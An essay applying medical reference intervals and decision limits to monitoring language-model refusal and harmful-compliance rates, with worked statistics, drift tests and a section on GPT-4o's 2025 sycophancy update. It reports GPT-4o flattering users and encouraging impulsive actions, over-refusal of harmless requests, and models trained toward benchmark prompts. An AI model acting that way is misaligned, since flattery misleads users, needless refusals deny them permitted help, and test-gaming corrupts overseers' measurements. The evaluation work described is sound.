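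A stable set point isn't necessarily healthy, however. Patients with high white-cell set points were nearly twice as likely to die as similar patients with low ones.

A doctor doesn't need 20 years of data to calculate a personal interval. *Prediction interval* gives an invented example with four glucose results that average 4.21 mmol/L. The standard deviation within one person is about 5%, or 0.21, so the next result should lie within

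4.21 ± 1.96 × 0.21 × √(1 + 1/4),

which is 3.75 to 4.67. The 1/4 allows for the uncertainty of an average based on only four results.

With so few results, one unusually high value can put the baseline too high. Extreme results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, which is called regression toward the mean. Røys and colleagues correct for it by moving the estimate toward the population average *μ*:

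set point = *μ* + *B* × (*x̄* − *μ*), where *B* = *σ*g² / (*σ*g² + *σ*i²/*n*).

Here *x̄* is the average of the person's *n* earlier results, *σ*g is the standard deviation between people, and *σ*i is the standard deviation within a person. With no earlier results, the method gives the ordinary population interval. As results accumulate, the interval narrows and moves toward the person's own average. After one result, *B* is 0.92 for creatinine but only 0.43 for cortisol, so a single cortisol result is much less informative about the person's set point than a single creatinine result.

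The researchers tested the method on 30 healthy volunteers who gave blood weekly for ten weeks. Of the albumin results, 4.7% fell outside the population interval and 0.3% fell outside the personal intervals. An interval should flag about 5% of healthy results, so one that flags so few is probably too wide to catch small changes. The researchers suspect that the hospital data used to set the personal limits varied more than the volunteers' carefully timed samples.

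With limits from the volunteer study instead, the personal intervals for cortisol flagged 16.4%, probably because some people's cortisol varies much more than others', while the method assumes that it varies equally in everyone. That assumption looks doubtful for AI models too, since the four models Larsen tested differed in how often their answers changed.

Røys and colleagues also warn doctors to choose the baseline samples carefully. If the patient was already ill when the samples were taken, the illness becomes part of that patient's normal range.

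### Measuring a refusal rate twice

Suppose a model refuses 4% of 1,000 independent harmless prompts. The standard error is

√(0.04 × 0.96 / 1,000) = 0.62 percentage points,

and the reference change value is 1.96 × √2 × 0.62, or about 1.7 points. If a second run with 1,000 new prompts gives 5%, the difference could easily be chance, but 6% would signal a change. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise with this test, the true rate would have to reach about 6.6%.

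This calculation covers only chance variation in the prompts and answers. The host's hardware and the judge can add more variation, which the tester can measure by repeating the test while nothing else changes. Flatland and colleagues describe veterinary guidelines for such studies that call for 10 to 15 healthy animals and weekly samples for at least four to six weeks. A similar design should work for models.

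Many testers reuse the same prompts, which changes the calculation. Only prompts whose outcome changes affect the difference between the runs. If the model newly refuses *b* of the *n* prompts and newly answers *c*, its refusal rate changes by (*b* − *c*)/*n*. For an unchanged model, the standard error of this difference is about √(*b* + *c*)/*n*.

For example, the model might refuse 40 of the 1,000 prompts in the first run and 50 in the second, with 15 new refusals and five new answers. The difference is 1 percentage point, with a standard error of √20/1,000, or 0.45 points. The difference is therefore 2.2 standard errors, enough to signal a change, although the same difference on fresh prompts would have been well below the threshold.

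The tester gains more when the model responds to each prompt more consistently. If every prompt had the same 4% chance of refusal each time, about 77 outcomes would change by luck alone, and the threshold would be 1.7 points again.

Results from reused prompts apply only to those prompts, and a developer may eventually train on them. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, therefore recommends testing each update on both a fixed set and a fresh one. It also proposes reporting the share of requests whose outcome changed, which is 2% in the example. This can reveal changes that cancel out in the overall rate. If a model newly refuses 30 of 1,000 prompts and newly answers 30 others, its over-refusal rate stays the same, but 6% of the outcomes are different. Some of those changes may be improvements, so someone has to review them. The measure also misses changes in the content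 of an answer when the model answers both before and after the update.

A change can be obvious against a model's own past and still look ordinary next to other models. If a model's over-refusal rate rises from 0.8% to 8% on 1,000 prompts, the difference is about eight standard errors. Yet both rates are within the range of 0.26% to 40.70% across the 21 models in *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*. Under the worked example's interval of 1% to 11.5%, the model would go from slightly abnormal to normal. The index of individuality for the 59 invented models in that example would be roughly 0.3, about the same as for creatinine.

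### Do models have individual habits?

A personal baseline is most useful if individuals differ from one another in lasting ways. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, looked for such differences by having ten open-weight models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how concrete or how emotionally exciting a word is. Each model rated each word five times per scale, for a total of 74.9 million ratings. The researchers then split the variation into four parts:

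rating = average + word + model + (model × word) + noise.

On average, the part of a word's rating that the models share accounted for 32.1% of the variance. Word-specific differences between models accounted for 16.9%, ranging from 4.8% for ratings of how positive a word is to 34.0% for ratings of how masculine or feminine it is. The remaining 51% consists of noise and each model's general tendency to rate high or low.

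Each model's deviations were also related across scales. Its deviations on one scale were 1.7 to 3.4 times as predictable from its own deviations on the other scales as from another model's. But the study concerns word ratings, not safety, and Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether these deviations predict how models behave in use.

Other apparent differences between models may come from how they are measured. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) compared 56 models with 20,993 people on a personality questionnaire. The people differed mostly in their traits, while the models differed mostly in response bias, such as a habit of choosing high numbers whichever way a statement is worded. Five models gave the same number for every item.

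For refusals, a general tendency to refuse is less of a problem, because it is part of what the tester wants to measure. A user who gets a refusal doesn't care whether it was specific to that request or the model refuses a lot in general. But two models that both refuse 4% of requests may refuse different ones, so a tester should save the outcome for every prompt as well as the overall rate.

### Testing every day

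Hosts can change a model without notice, so a tester may want to repeat the test daily. Repeating a test with a fixed 5% false-alarm rate that often would produce too many false alarms. If the baseline is well established and the daily results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95^30, or 79%. Over a year, the tester could expect about 18 false alarms.

Factories and laboratories use control charts to track repeated checks. They plot each result against the usual average and investigate any that fall outside the control limits, which are traditionally three standard deviations from the average. For the model that refuses 4% of 1,000 prompts, with new prompts each day, the standard deviation is 0.62 percentage points, so the limits are 2.1% and 5.9%. If the model doesn't change, a result will fall outside them about once in 370 daily checks, or about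 once a year.

Such wide limits are slow to reveal small changes. If the true rate rises to 5%, only about one result in ten will exceed 5.9%, so the tester will wait nine or ten days on average. A weighted moving average can shorten the wait by combining each new result *x* with the previous average:

new average = *λx* + (1 − *λ*) × previous average.

With *λ* = 0.2, this average varies a third as much as the daily results, so the limits narrow to 3.4% and 4.6%. The tester would then typically detect the rise to 5% in about five days.

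Setting the limits accurately can take a lot of baseline data. Wu and Apley (2026), in *Bootstrapped Control Limits for Score-Based Concept Drift Control Charts*, study control charts for predictive models. They note that an earlier method needed a separate baseline sample of far more than 1,000 observations for a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000. Their own method instead resamples the model's training data, which outside testers rarely have.

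Another option is a sequential test, which limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period, however often the tester checks. In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) use the same betting principle as Li's test for judge drift. They send each prompt to both the original model and the current one, then score both answers. Using a small neural network that learns from earlier rounds, they bet that the two sets of scores differ. They set the alarm so that an unchanged model has at most a 5% chance of ever triggering it.

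To try this out, the researchers fine-tuned three small models to remove their safety training and saved ten versions of each along the way. They compared how toxic the answers were. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time within 2,000 answers. Larger changes took fewer answers to detect, and the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

The test also lets the tester set a tolerance for small changes, which seems essential because almost any update changes something. It requires answers from the original model, so a tester should save plenty before the host retires that model.

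*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) recommends this kind of monitoring for refusals and other behavior after deployment. Xie warns that real conversations aren't independent, because users react to earlier answers. A host monitoring its own logs would have to account for this, but a tester who sends each prompt in a new conversation mostly avoids the problem.

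A much cheaper check can show whether anything at all has changed. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months. The tester sends a very short prompt, such as "x", and records the probabilities the model assigns to possible first tokens of its answer. These probabilities fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the method compares averages over several requests. In experiments on small open models, it could detect a single step of further training. An hourly check costs about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing.

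The researchers found 36 likely changes among 147 hosted models at six of the hosts. They can't tell what caused a change, and the cause may be harmless, such as new hardware. The method is probably best used to trigger a proper refusal test, like reflex testing in a laboratory. It won't work everywhere, because only 23% of the hosted models they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many hosts, return these probabilities.

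### The sycophancy update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI saw that something was wrong and changed the system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

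OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model for the kind of answers users had marked with a thumbs-up. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Before the launch, automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway.

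None of OpenAI's deployment tests tracked sycophancy. Daily checks of the over-refusal rate would probably have missed it too, because that rate doesn't measure flattery. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose testing each category of risk separately before a company accepts an update. They report early evidence that such tests can catch problems that overall scores miss.

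To catch this problem, OpenAI would have needed a set of prompts that invite flattery, such as requests for an opinion on a bad plan, and results from earlier GPT-4o versions on those prompts. The set needn't have been large. If the old version praised 10% of 500 bad plans and the new one praised 20% (invented figures), the difference would be more than four standard errors.

OpenAI would also have had to test the finished combination of changes, preferably with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations switched on, because OpenAI found that memory sometimes made the sycophancy worse. Finally, it would have had to stop the launch if the result was bad. The trial with users did compare the new version with the old one, but it measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behavior problems block a launch.

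Even a good test of this kind would have shown only whether sycophancy had increased. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while before the update, so the earlier version may not have been a healthy baseline.

### When a new version is a new individual

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o within a year, all under the same name. A tester can pool results from all five into one baseline if they count as the same individual, but needs a separate baseline for each if they count as different individuals.

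Chauvin and colleagues count two services as equivalent only if they have the same distribution of answers to every prompt, so even new hardware could create a new individual. This definition suits a researcher who needs to reproduce an experiment exactly, but it is too strict for monitoring, because every update would make the old baseline irrelevant just when the tester needs it.

A model's name is too loose a way to identify it when comparing it with its own past, because the deployment can change under the same name. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which users of X got a version of the chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt.

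Doctors handle a similar problem when someone donates a kidney. The donor is still the same person, but their creatinine settles at a higher level afterwards. Doctors compare the new level with the old one to see how well the remaining kidney is working, then use the new level as the baseline for later tests.

Testers could treat a model update in much the same way. To estimate a model's ordinary variation, they would use only results from periods with no known change to its weights, settings, system prompt or filters. After an update, they would compare the new version with the old one and then start a new baseline.

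A model trained from scratch is better treated as a new individual, even if it keeps the family name. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, over-refusal rates varied so much across the three generations of small Llama models that one generation's rate was a poor guide to the next. For a new model, the tester could start with the population interval and give the model's own results more weight as they accumulate, as Røys and colleagues do for patients.

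Starting a new baseline after every update can hide a gradual change. If five updates each raised the over-refusal rate by 1 percentage point, every step would be below the 1.7-point threshold for fresh prompts, but the rate would rise from 4% to 9%. Testers should also compare each version with the first one.

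## Why a normal result is not the same as an acceptable one

Eleven American medical associations set new cholesterol goals in March 2026, according to the American College of Cardiology's *ACC/AHA Issue Updated Guideline for Managing Lipids, Cholesterol* (2026). Pharmacy Times' *Earlier Intervention, Lower Cholesterol* (2026) lists the goals for LDL, the kind of cholesterol that builds up in arteries, as below 100 mg/dL for people at borderline or intermediate risk, below 70 for those at high risk, and below 55 for those at very high risk who already have artery disease. In a national health survey, about 33%, 7% and 3% of people had LDL below these respective levels, according to *Concordance of apolipoprotein B concentration with the Friedewald, Martin-Hopkins, and Sampson formulas*.

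About 97% of Americans have more LDL than a very-high-risk patient should. If a laboratory used the survey as its reference population, the lower limit of its normal range would be just under 55 mg/dL, so the patient's target would be at the very bottom of that range.

### Decision limits

The cholesterol goals are decision limits. Doctors use a reference interval to judge whether a result is typical of healthy people, and a decision limit to judge whether the risk of a particular harm is high enough to act. Ceriotti and Henny (2008), in *Are my Laboratory Results Normal?*, point out that one test can have several decision limits, because the limit depends on the clinical question and the kind of patient. The table shows some of their examples.

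| Test | Reference interval | Decision limits |
|---|---|---|
| Hemoglobin, men | 14.0 to 17.5 g/dL | 13.0 for anemia, 7.0 for a transfusion |
| Fasting glucose | 70 to 115 mg/dL | 100 for impaired glucose control, 126 for diabetes |
| Potassium | 3.6 to 4.8 mmol/L | 5 for high potassium, 6.0 to 6.5 for a threat to life |

A man with a hemoglobin of 13.5 g/dL is outside the reference interval but isn't anemic. A person with a fasting glucose of 110 mg/dL is inside the reference interval for glucose but already has impaired glucose control.

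The width of a reference interval is also not based on risk. Timbrell notes that no theory shows that 95% is the best share of healthy people to include, and cites an argument for using 99.9%. That would cut a healthy person's chance of at least one false alarm in ten tests from 40% to 1%, but it would also make more sick people look normal.

The glucose limits for diagnosing diabetes were based on health outcomes. *What's in a number* (Gounden and Moodley, 2025) describes three fairly small studies behind the American criteria of 1979. Researchers gave sugar drinks to people without diabetic eye disease, measured their glucose, and followed them for three to eight years to see who developed the disease. In 1997 an expert panel lowered the fasting limit from 7.8 to 7.0 mmol/L (140 to 126 mg/dL). It left the limit for the sugar-drink test at 11.1 mmol/L because many large studies had already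 used that figure. A patient can have diabetes according to one test but not the other.

Decision limits are partly conventions too. Ceriotti and Henny say that experts often choose a number because it is easy to remember, which is how the total cholesterol limit came to be 200 mg/dL in America and 5.00 mmol/L (about 190 mg/dL) in Europe. *Reference intervals for hemoglobin and mean corpuscular volume* notes that outcome studies are often unavailable. Its example is the World Health Organization (WHO) anemia limit for young children, 110 g/L, which is higher than the lower reference limit for healthy Canadian children. Doctors who use the WHO limit may therefore label some healthy children anemic.

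### Weighing misses against false alarms

The most careful way to set a decision limit, which Sunderman proposed in 1975, takes account of how common the disease is and what each kind of mistake costs. In symbols, the laboratory looks for the limit with the lowest

expected cost = *p* × (1 − sensitivity) × *M* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity) × *F*.

Here *p* is the share of tested people who have the disease, *M* is the harm from missing a sick person, and *F* is the harm from a false alarm. Sensitivity is the share of sick people who test positive, and specificity is the share of healthy people who test negative. A reference interval fixes the specificity without taking into account anything else in the formula.

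Suppose, using invented figures, that 10% of new models are dangerous and that a tester can flag models with a harmful compliance rate above either 5% or 2%. With the 5% limit, which is the upper reference limit, the tester clears 97.5% of sound models but catches only 60% of dangerous ones. With the 2% limit, the tester clears 80% of sound models and catches 90% of dangerous ones. If a miss is as bad as a false alarm, and each false alarm counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss per model is 0.06 for the reference limit and 0.19 for the stricter one. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the expected losses are 0.82 and 0.38. The stricter limit becomes the better choice once a miss is more than about five times as bad as a false alarm.

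Testers don't have reliable figures of this kind for language models, and medicine rarely has them either. Ceriotti and Henny, writing 33 years after Sunderman, could name only a few limits set this way.

### The argument from normal to safe

A developer who releases a model because its safety results are normal is relying on an argument with three premises:

1. The reference models are safe.
2. Harm rises only outside their range.
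3. The test covers the harms that matter.

If all three premises are true, a model inside the range is safe enough, but there are reasons to doubt each of them.

Screening can't guarantee that the reference models are safe. In *Nationwide Multicenter Reference Interval Study for 28 Common Biochemical Analytes in China*, the upper reference limits for total cholesterol, LDL, triglycerides and uric acid were all above the decision limits. The researchers had used a statistical method to reduce the influence of hidden disease, but it didn't lower the reference limits enough. They thought stricter screening might narrow the gap but would make recruitment too hard.

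Even the best members of a group can fall short. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that none of nine AI companies earned better than a C+ from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The index grades companies, including their governance and transparency, so it doesn't measure how safely any model behaves. Someone who disagrees with the institute's standards can also reject the grades. But a fixed standard lets a grader conclude that the whole field falls below it, which a reference interval alone does not.

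Harm from cholesterol and glucose can rise even within the reference range. Gounden and Moodley write that no achievable glucose level completely rules out damage to small blood vessels. Reference intervals can also be too wide to detect a risky combination of results. In *Unsupervised Descriptive Phenotyping of Cardiometabolic Laboratory Patterns from a Routine Five-Analyte Panel*, checking each result against its interval missed 70% of cases of a pattern involving triglycerides and HDL cholesterol, while a single guideline rule identified more of them.

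The harm a language model does depends on how much it is used as well as how often it answers harmful requests unsafely. A model that receives ten million harmful requests and answers 1% of them unsafely gives 100,000 unsafe answers. A model that receives only 10,000 and answers 10% of them unsafely gives 1,000. The tester would flag the second model, although the first probably does much more damage.

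A normal result also doesn't rule out a fault that the test doesn't measure. *Reference ranges for clinical electrophysiology of vision* makes the same point about eye disease. An update that made GPT-4o flatter users passed OpenAI's tests because none of them measured flattery. AILuminate uses single requests, and Ghosh and colleagues expect an expert who adapts attacks to a particular model to get substantially more unsafe answers from it. In their preliminary work with PRISM Eval, an automated search raised the effectiveness of its prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. MLCommons therefore tells readers that a good grade means a model poses no more risk than the reference models, "not that it is risk free".

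### A fault that every model shares

Imagine that a popular medical website once printed a dose of a children's medicine that was ten times too high, and that every developer trained its models on copies of the page. All the models on the market now repeat the error. When parents ask about this medicine, models that are sound by every criterion anyone has thought of give the dangerous dose in 96% to 100% of their answers. Nobody has yet traced an injury to a model.

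A new developer happens to leave the page out of its training data, and its model gives the dangerous dose only 3% of the time. The reference interval is 96% to 100%, so this is the only model classed as abnormal. If the tester used only an upper limit, this model would not be flagged, but all the others would still pass.

The false premise here is that the reference models are safe. Adding more models wouldn't help, because they would all have the same error, and better statistics wouldn't help either. Stricter screening would help only if it checked doses against a source other than the models. A decision limit based on the harm the overdose does to a child might be 0.1%, and every model, including the new one, would fail it.

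A defender of reference intervals could fairly reply that the abnormal result might be how people discover the reference group's error. A tester who compares the new model's answers with a pharmacist's handbook will find that the model is usually right. This works only if the tester responds to an abnormal result by investigating both the model and its reference group. A developer who is simply told to bring the model back into the normal range would make the model worse.

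The example is extreme, but a less visible fault could spread in the same way because models share so much of their training data. One such fault would be a habit of agreeing with users who are losing touch with reality.

### What an interval offers when nobody knows the outcomes

The main advantage of a reference interval is that a tester can build one without knowing how much harm a behavior causes. The diabetes studies took up to eight years, and most language models don't stay in use that long. Many outcomes are also hard to trace because a host, unlike a hospital that can examine a patient's eyes, rarely learns what a user did after reading an answer.

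An interval can also flag an unusually low result. Decision limits often have only one side because doctors set them for a particular danger. If a tester had only a maximum for over-refusal, a model that had lost its safeguards and refused nothing would pass.

Comparing models also shows what developers can currently achieve. People will probably ignore a limit of zero unsafe answers if no useful model can meet it. MLCommons tied most of the grades in its AILuminate benchmark to existing models, partly to avoid this problem.

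Developers advertise such comparisons too. In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection reports that its open-weight model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. Reflection presents the 88.9% as the highest rate among open-weight models on the Pareto frontier, which normally means the models that no other model beats on every measure. If so, a customer choosing between those models has a reason to choose Beam. But Beam neither refused nor redirected about 11% of the harmful requests. Whether that is acceptable depends on what those requests were and how Beam answered them, which the ranking doesn't show.

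### When the population moves

Timbrell notes that ISO 15189, the international standard for medical laboratories, requires them to review their reference intervals periodically. A tester who re-derives the limits for models every year will keep up with the technology, but the limits can also loosen if the models get worse. If harmful compliance among the reference models rose by half a percentage point a year, an upper limit of 5% would become 10% after ten years, even if no model was ever an outlier.

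The limits can also become too strict if the tester sets each new interval using only models that fell within the previous year's. Each interval would then hold the central 95% of the previous 95%. Even if the models never changed, the fifth interval would hold only 0.95^5, or 77%, of the original population, and nearly a quarter of equally sound models would be outside it.

Freezing the limits avoids both problems. A tester who kept the 2026 interval could see in 2030 whether models had become safer or less safe. However, a frozen interval gradually stops describing what is normal. If models improved a lot, a careless developer could pass for years with results far worse than everyone else's.

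AILuminate recalculates its reference but mostly avoids the downward drift, because the reference is the second-best score among the small open models. Adding a model can only leave the reference unchanged or make it stricter, provided the older models stay on the list and the test stays the same. A reference interval, however, can loosen as models are added, because it is based on ordinary models as well as the best ones.

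The top AILuminate grade, Excellent, has a fixed limit of 0.1% violations, which the designers chose as an ideal that current systems had not reached. If the reference rate fell to 0.05%, a system at 0.1% would have twice the reference rate. It would still get an Excellent under the fixed limit, even though that ratio would earn it only a Fair. MLCommons would then have to decide, on grounds other than the scores, whether 0.1% was still a demanding standard or had been safe enough all along.

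Fixed limits also need revision. Ceriotti and Henny describe how the decision limit for triglycerides fell from 250 to 200 and then to 150 mg/dL in three successive American reports, and they attribute such changes to new scientific information. A safety threshold should likewise change when people learn more about the harm, not just because most models now exceed it.

It would probably be most useful to publish a current interval next to a frozen one, each with its date. If a model fell inside the 2030 interval but outside the 2026 one, readers would know that the whole group had shifted and could ask why.

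### Training toward the interval

Once an interval affects sales or regulation, developers have a reason to train their models to fall inside it. This may be good, since a developer whose model refuses 20% of harmless requests might find out why and fix the problem. But the developer could also train the model on requests that resemble the test, which improves the score without changing much for users.

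If many developers aimed for the middle of the reference interval, they would distort the interval itself. The next set of scores would cluster near the middle, the limits would move closer together, and a sound model whose developer hadn't aimed for a particular score could fall outside them.

A lower limit on over-refusal creates an especially bad incentive. Suppose the interval from the 59 invented models is 1% to 11.5%, and a model refuses only 0.4% of harmless requests and almost never gives an unsafe answer. The easiest way to bring that model into the interval would be to make it refuse more harmless requests. A tester can prevent this by treating a result below the limit only as a reason to check how often the model complies with harmful requests, and clearing the model if that rate is low.

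MLCommons makes this kind of training harder by keeping some of its prompts hidden. It also keeps secret how AILuminate combines the verdicts of its judge models, so that nobody can use the details to get a perfect score. This secrecy also prevents outsiders from fully checking the grades. Developers do get practice prompts, and if a model does much better on those than on similar hidden ones, it has probably learned the test.

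### Fixed thresholds in safety frameworks

Several leading developers have published safety frameworks, which are policies on what they will do when a model becomes capable of serious harm. The thresholds in these policies resemble decision limits. In 2026, Anthropic used two such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models. The lower threshold concerns help with existing weapons, and the higher one concerns help with novel weapons. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold in that model's September system card. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one.

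Whether a result is acceptable does not depend on how many other models have reached the same point. If every leading model could help someone make a known weapon, that ability would be normal, but each model would still need strong safeguards. A tester who used a reference interval would notice only the models that were unusually helpful or unhelpful.

These thresholds are less exact than the ones for diabetes because they describe an ability in words, and experts have to judge which test results amount to it. Researchers could wait to see whose eyes were damaged by diabetes, but nobody can calibrate a weapons threshold by waiting for attacks. A closer medical comparison is the critical value, a result so dangerous that the laboratory contacts the doctor at once. Ceriotti and Henny say that laboratories usually base critical values on clinical experience, without statistical support, but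 these values are still useful.

A framework can also make a developer's duties depend on what its competitors do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

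The reasoning behind the clause is that a second dangerous system adds little risk if anyone can already use the first. This is plausible for a harm that one determined person could cause with whichever model is available. It is much less plausible for harms that grow with the number of users, since most people would never have looked for the first system. If several developers had such a clause, each could also relax its standards a little in response to the last. A reference interval ties the expected standard to the central 95% of sound models, whereas under this clause one careless developer would be enough to lower it, although the conditions limit how far. The EU's rule on "similarly safe or safer" models also relies on a comparison, but it requires the reference model to have an acceptable risk.

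### A report with both numbers

When a good decision limit exists, laboratories often print it in place of the reference interval. For fasting glucose, Ceriotti and Henny recommend printing 100 mg/dL with a note that it is a decision limit. *Consensus document for lipid profile testing and reporting in Spanish clinical laboratories* recommends giving desirable cholesterol values according to the patient's risk. Decision limits for model safety are much less certain, so a report should give both the reference interval and the decision limit, and say where the decision limit came from.

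One way to derive a limit on harmful compliance is to start from the amount of harm that somebody is prepared to tolerate:

highest acceptable rate = tolerated cases per year / (harmful requests per year × chance that an unsafe answer leads to harm).

For example, a host might expect 10,000 requests a year for help with a serious crime, and estimate that one unsafe answer in 1,000 would lead to such a crime. If it tolerates one such crime in ten years, the limit on the rate of unsafe answers is 0.1 / (10,000 × 0.001), or 1%. With ten times as many users, the limit falls to 0.1%, while the reference interval stays the same. The chance of harm will often be a guess, but writing it down lets other people dispute it.

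The table shows how such a report might look. All its figures are invented, and some of them come from earlier examples.

| Behavior | Result | Expected range | Decision limit | What the tester does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-refusal | 0.4% | 1% to 11.5% | 8% | Checks that harmful compliance is low |
| Help with serious crime | 2% | up to 4% | 1% | Stops the release, although the result is normal |
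| Copying protected text | 9% | up to 6% | 15% | Looks for the cause but can allow the release |
| Praise for bad plans | 12% | 5% to 20% | none yet | Asks someone to decide whether 12% is acceptable |

The decision limit should determine whether a model is released, and the reference interval should determine what the tester investigates. An abnormal result can still delay a release, because it may mean that the measurement was wrong or that the model has an unexpected fault. But a model that is over the decision limit should never be released just because its result is normal. Where no decision limit exists, as for praise in the table, the person who approves the release should record why the rate is acceptable, and the reason should not be only that other models behave the same way.

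The order of the two comparisons also matters. Ceriotti and Henny describe a doctor who compares a hemoglobin result with the reference interval first, and checks the decision limits only if the result is too low. This works because the limits for anemia and transfusion both fall below the interval. With LDL, the same doctor would stop at "normal" and miss most of the patients who need treatment. Nobody knows in advance whether a safety threshold will fall inside the range of existing models, so testers should check the threshold first.

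Testers should also allow for chance when they compare a model's rate of unsafe answers with a limit. If a model gives unsafe answers to five of 1,000 independent requests, its measured rate is 0.5%, but its true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.05% (the one-sided 95% upper bound). The tester therefore hasn't shown that the model meets a limit of 1%. With four unsafe answers, the bound would be about 0.9%, and the model would pass.
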